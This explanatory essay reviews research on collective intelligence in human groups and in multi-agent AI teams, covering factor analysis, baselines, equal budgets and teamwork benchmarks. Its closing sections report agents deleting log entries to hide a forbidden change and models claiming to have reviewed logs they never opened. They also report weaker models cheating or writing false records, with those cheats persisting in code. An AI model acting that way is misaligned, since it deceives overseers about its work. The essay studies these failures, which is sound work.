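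People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. They call the main factor general intelligence, and it usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in individuals' scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups.

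Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources, then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks and an architectural design exercise. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in groups' scores in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. The researchers called it *collective intelligence*, or c. Groups with a higher c did better at draughts, with a correlation of 0.52.

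The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. It came from five tasks, and the average factor would account for 20% even if the tasks were unrelated. If every pair among k tasks has a correlation of r, the main factor accounts for (1 + (k−1)r)/k of the variation. The average correlation was 0.28, which gives 42% for five tasks. Two tasks with that correlation share only about 8% of their variation, so a group's score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on another.

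Across both studies, c correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups had a higher c when their members were better at recognising emotions from pictures of eyes (0.26) and when they shared speaking turns more equally. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the emotion test. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* warns that many people score near the top of that test, which makes it a poor measure of differences between them.

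A group's c measures its performance relative to other groups, not to its own members, so a high c is not evidence of strong synergy. The group with the highest c could still do worse than its best member on every task.

### Doubts about the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and concluded that the evidence for collective intelligence was weak. The general factor explained little of the variation in scores on many of the tasks, and they thought two statistical artefacts might have exaggerated even that little. One was that some groups seemed to make little effort. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, except that one group in ten hardly tried and scored two standard deviations lower on everything, the correlation between tasks would be 0.26, almost as high as in the first study. The other artefact was that the data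 were nested, because the same people contribute to all of their group's scores.

In their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) argue that the data do not support this explanation. Whether effort is an artefact also depends on the purpose of the test. An employer would want to know whether a team reliably tries hard, and Steiner counted poor motivation as a process loss.

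In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. The factor also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. The best predictor of collective intelligence was how the members worked together, which was about twice as important as their individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021).

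Woolley and Malone, who proposed the factor, were part of this team. Across 19 samples, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt involving Woolley or her collaborators reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed to. But only seven samples were independent, and six of those had 65 groups or fewer, so some of the failures could be due to chance.

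Rowe and colleagues also found that c correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, while members' average intelligence had almost no correlation (0.06). Yet in three earlier meta-analyses, the correlation between average intelligence and group performance was 0.28. *High-performing teams* cites research by Bates and Gupta in which members' average intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups' test scores.

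Groups that do well on one task therefore seem somewhat more likely to do well on another, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the members' own ability. One number may also not be enough to describe a group's ability. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies with the same number of people and groups, and found that a model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning fitted best.

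### When the best member is only lucky

To find out whether a group does worse than its best member, we need that member's score, which luck can inflate. Suppose five people each have a true accuracy of 70% and take a test of 100 questions. Their scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer will average about 75% even though all five are equally good.

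If a team's accuracy is 72% and every member's true accuracy is lower, the team will still seem three points worse than its best member when that member happens to score 75%. The relative synergy gap has the same problem because it uses the best member's score.

The error grows with the number of members and shrinks with the number of questions:

| Members, all with 70% accuracy | Average top score on 100 questions | Average top score on 1,000 questions |
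|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 72% |
| 30 | 79% | 73% |

The remedy, as in the proposed airline trial, is to choose the best member on one set of questions and compare that person with the team on another. The chosen member will then average 70% on the second set and the team 72%. If their errors are independent, the test needs about 8,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer if the member and the team tend to get the same questions right.

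This method slightly underestimates the best member when one member really is better than the rest. If one person has an accuracy of 80% and the other four 70%, the best person is chosen about 85% of the time using a first set of 100 questions. The chosen member therefore averages 78.5% on the second set instead of 80%. But 78.5% is the accuracy an organisation could actually achieve by testing its staff and following the top scorer.

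Choosing the best of many teams can also overstate what a team can do, because the winning team may have been lucky. Fortuna and Bertalanič avoided this when they compared their mixed team with its strongest model. They picked the best of 56 possible teams of five on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The strongest model probably didn't come first by luck either, because it scored ten points more than the second-best model when each worked alone.

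### Giving both sides the same budget

A team usually uses more resources than one member, and the extra resources might explain its success. Five people who meet for two hours use ten hours of work. A fair test would compare the team with one member who has ten hours, or with five people who work separately for two hours each and combine their answers by vote.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's results, teams of five copies of a model got 34% of a set of school mathematics problems right by voting on their first answers. After two rounds in which the agents read one another's answers and revised their own, accuracy rose to 62%. But the instructions had told the agents to answer before explaining their reasoning, so the later rounds also gave them a chance to reason before giving their final answers. A single agent that could write five times as much text gained 12 points. The rest of the gain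 may not show the value of teamwork either, because nobody tested agents that revised their answers alone. Revising with one other agent helped as much as revising with 29.

A team can finish work sooner than one worker but cost more, so which does better can depend on whether we measure time or money. By Amdahl's law, if 90% of the work can proceed in parallel, five workers can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If the employer pays all five until the end, the work costs at least 1.4 times as much. If only 20% can proceed in parallel, they finish at most 1.2 times as fast and cost over four times as much. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs and measured how long they took. The teams generally fell short of the theoretical limit on speed, even when the work was easy to divide.

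Giving single agents and teams the same limit does not ensure that they use the same amount. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) set the same maximum number of steps for both. By their measure of overhead, the teams still used between 58% and 515% more turns, depending on how they were organised. A single agent might have closed part of the performance gap by trying each task several times. Researchers should therefore report how much each side used as well as its limit.

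### Why results need a task type

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents that debated as equals, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The table compares the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team with those of single agents on five of the sets.

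| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

An average over these tasks would hide the most useful result, which is that the value of coordination depends on the task. In financial analysis, several agents could research different parts of a question at the same time, and adding a coordinator raised the score from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. One agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

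Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model from features of the teams and tasks. It was better at choosing between teams than at predicting how well they would do. It picked the best way to organise the agents in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

"Error amplification" estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. It was 17.2 for teams whose members never communicated and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. But teams failed their tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

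Fortuna and Bertalanič's September 2026 study compared two of Steiner's task types, using 13 models and teams of up to 30 copies of each. On disjunctive tasks, where one right answer is enough if the team recognises it, larger teams had more potential but hardly used it.

| Percentage correct | One agent | At least one of 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34.3 | 54.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 29.7 | 47.1 |
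| Difficult general knowledge | 52.4 | 67.7 |
| School science | 83.1 | 88.4 |

Increasing a team from two agents to 30 raised the accuracy of its vote by at most 1.3 percentage points on any set of questions. More votes only make the team more likely to choose the model's most common answer, which is wrong on many questions.

On a compensatory task, where the team averages rough numerical estimates, copies of one model gained little for a different reason, which is that about 87% of their squared error came from mistakes all the copies shared. Thirty agents got within a factor of ten of the right answer 33.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% for one agent. Mixing different models helped more. The team of five small models had a typical error 26% lower than its average member's.

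The answer key can also be wrong. On 27% of the estimation questions, the official answer differed from the models' typical estimate by a factor of more than a thousand. Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated the analysis without these questions. All the scores rose, but larger teams still gained little.

In an earlier paper, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the same two researchers fitted a formula to 44 combinations of models, tasks and ways of working together. The share of its potential that a team of N agents uses is

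R(N) = 1/(1 + c(N−1)N^(−β)).

Here c measures how much the agents duplicate one another (it is not the collective intelligence factor), and β measures how much this duplication eases as the team grows. If β is zero, the team is never worth more than 1/c independent agents. For copies of one model that debated their answers, this limit was between 1.2 and 1.8 on all three tasks. The formula fitted every combination closely, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth curves, so this does not prove that it would predict a new team's results.

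### Testing agents as teammates

A developer building a team of models also needs to know which ones work well with others. Wu and colleagues' November 2026 test covers eight aspects of teamwork with 30 tasks each, drawn from accident reports, clinical cases, negotiations and existing tests of AI models. They found that leading models rarely hold out for the best deal.

Each model does every task in three versions. It first works alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves this way count towards its score. It then works with a cooperative teammate, and finally with one that causes a problem, such as hiding a false result or getting upset and withdrawing. This last teammate chooses from prewritten lines according to how other AI models classify the tested model's replies, so every model faces the same problem. A program checks the final result.

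The table shows the average scores of five leading models and of seven models whose developers publish their weights.

| Aspect of teamwork | Leading models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | 100 | 78 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | 96 | 75 |
| Sharing and seeking information | 88 | 30 |
| Keeping the team on track | 83 | 53 |
| Taking over work from a weaker model | 81 | 45 |
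| Taking initiative | 73 | 16 |
| Emotional intelligence | 45 | 9 |
| Handling conflict | 16 | 25 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, 76.6, which rose to 82.2 with more reasoning effort. Every model passed most tasks with a cooperative teammate, but a difficult teammate lowered scores by 20 to 47 points.

The models failed in two main ways. When they did not take initiative or seek information, they usually had not noticed the problem. In one study of six models, they acted in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed that somebody needed help. In 88 of their 91 failures, they had not noticed the need. Distraction made this worse. Three leading models took initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet working day and 72% on a busy one. In conflicts, models mostly noticed the problem but gave in.

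The conflict scores are the least convincing part of the test because they may reward stubbornness. A model gets half marks for refusing to give in, even if it does not reach the best agreement. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest conflict score, 53, but scored zero for initiative and had the second-lowest overall average. Wu and colleagues found that models that gave in reached agreements more often than firmer models did, and that their agreements were worth about as much.

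Models with greater general capability tended to be better teammates, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. The test does not show whether a team of high scorers would do well together, because it changes one member at a time and prescribes how the difficult teammate behaves. Wu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Why members' scores do not settle a team's score

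A team's accuracy can vary widely even when each member's accuracy is fixed. Suppose five people take a test of 15 yes-or-no questions, each gets nine right, and the majority decides the team's answers. If exactly three people are right on every question, the team gets all 15 right. If all five are right on the same five questions and exactly two are right on each of the other ten, the team gets only five right, four fewer than each member got alone.

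Kim and colleagues found that the same models did much better in teams than alone at financial analysis, but much worse at planning. Strong members therefore do not guarantee a strong team, and a team's failure does not prove that its members are weak.

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The researchers posted problems there without telling the agents that these were tests. The network did worse than individual leading models on hard questions and rarely combined facts from several posts, mainly because most posts got no reply. Agents that did respond could often combine the facts correctly.

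MoltBook's agents did not have to answer, so the test measured what they did without an organiser rather than what they could have done with one. The comparison with leading models compares the group with its best member only if those models were among the agents on the network. Still, the test shows that two million agents can achieve very little together if they ignore one another.

### Four things to measure

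A full assessment should test a collective's performance, self-knowledge, consistency and adherence to standards, and report each separately. If the results were combined into one score, a carmaker could offset hiding a safety fault by selling more cars.

Measuring a collective's performance requires comparing it with its best member on several types of task, with equal budgets for both and a separate set of questions for choosing that member. It is also useful to compare the collective with an ideal-pooling baseline, which is the score it would get if it made the best use of its members' answers. This comparison shows whether the collective lacked the right answer or failed to choose it. A report of the results should also describe how the members worked together, since the same agents may do well under a coordinator and badly in a debate.

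To test self-knowledge, an examiner can set a deadline and ask questions that the organisation's own records answer. Some questions should have no answer in the records, to show whether staff admit this or invent one. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test in which a model had to review the work of its teammates, one of which had deleted log entries to hide a forbidden change. In 74% of runs with 16 teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made claims about all the logs. With up to four teammates, they never did this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log. All the leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so a test with only a few files would not have revealed the problem.

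A test of consistency needs two kinds of question. Repeated cases, like the insurance claim sent to ten offices, measure error incoherence, and connected questions, like the three in the contract case, reveal contradictions. The examiner should also count unanswered questions, because an organisation can avoid contradicting itself by not answering.

Measuring adherence to standards requires giving the same job to single members and to the whole organisation. Shen and colleagues did this and found that some AI organisations behaved less ethically than single agents. The results should list refusals separately, so that an organisation cannot score well just by doing nothing.

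The test should also include work that someone else has started. Wu and colleagues had leading models take over from weaker ones that had cheated, endorsed misconduct or written false records. The leading models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In 44 of the 165 programming tasks they took over, the final code still contained the earlier model's cheat, sometimes even though the new model had pointed it out.
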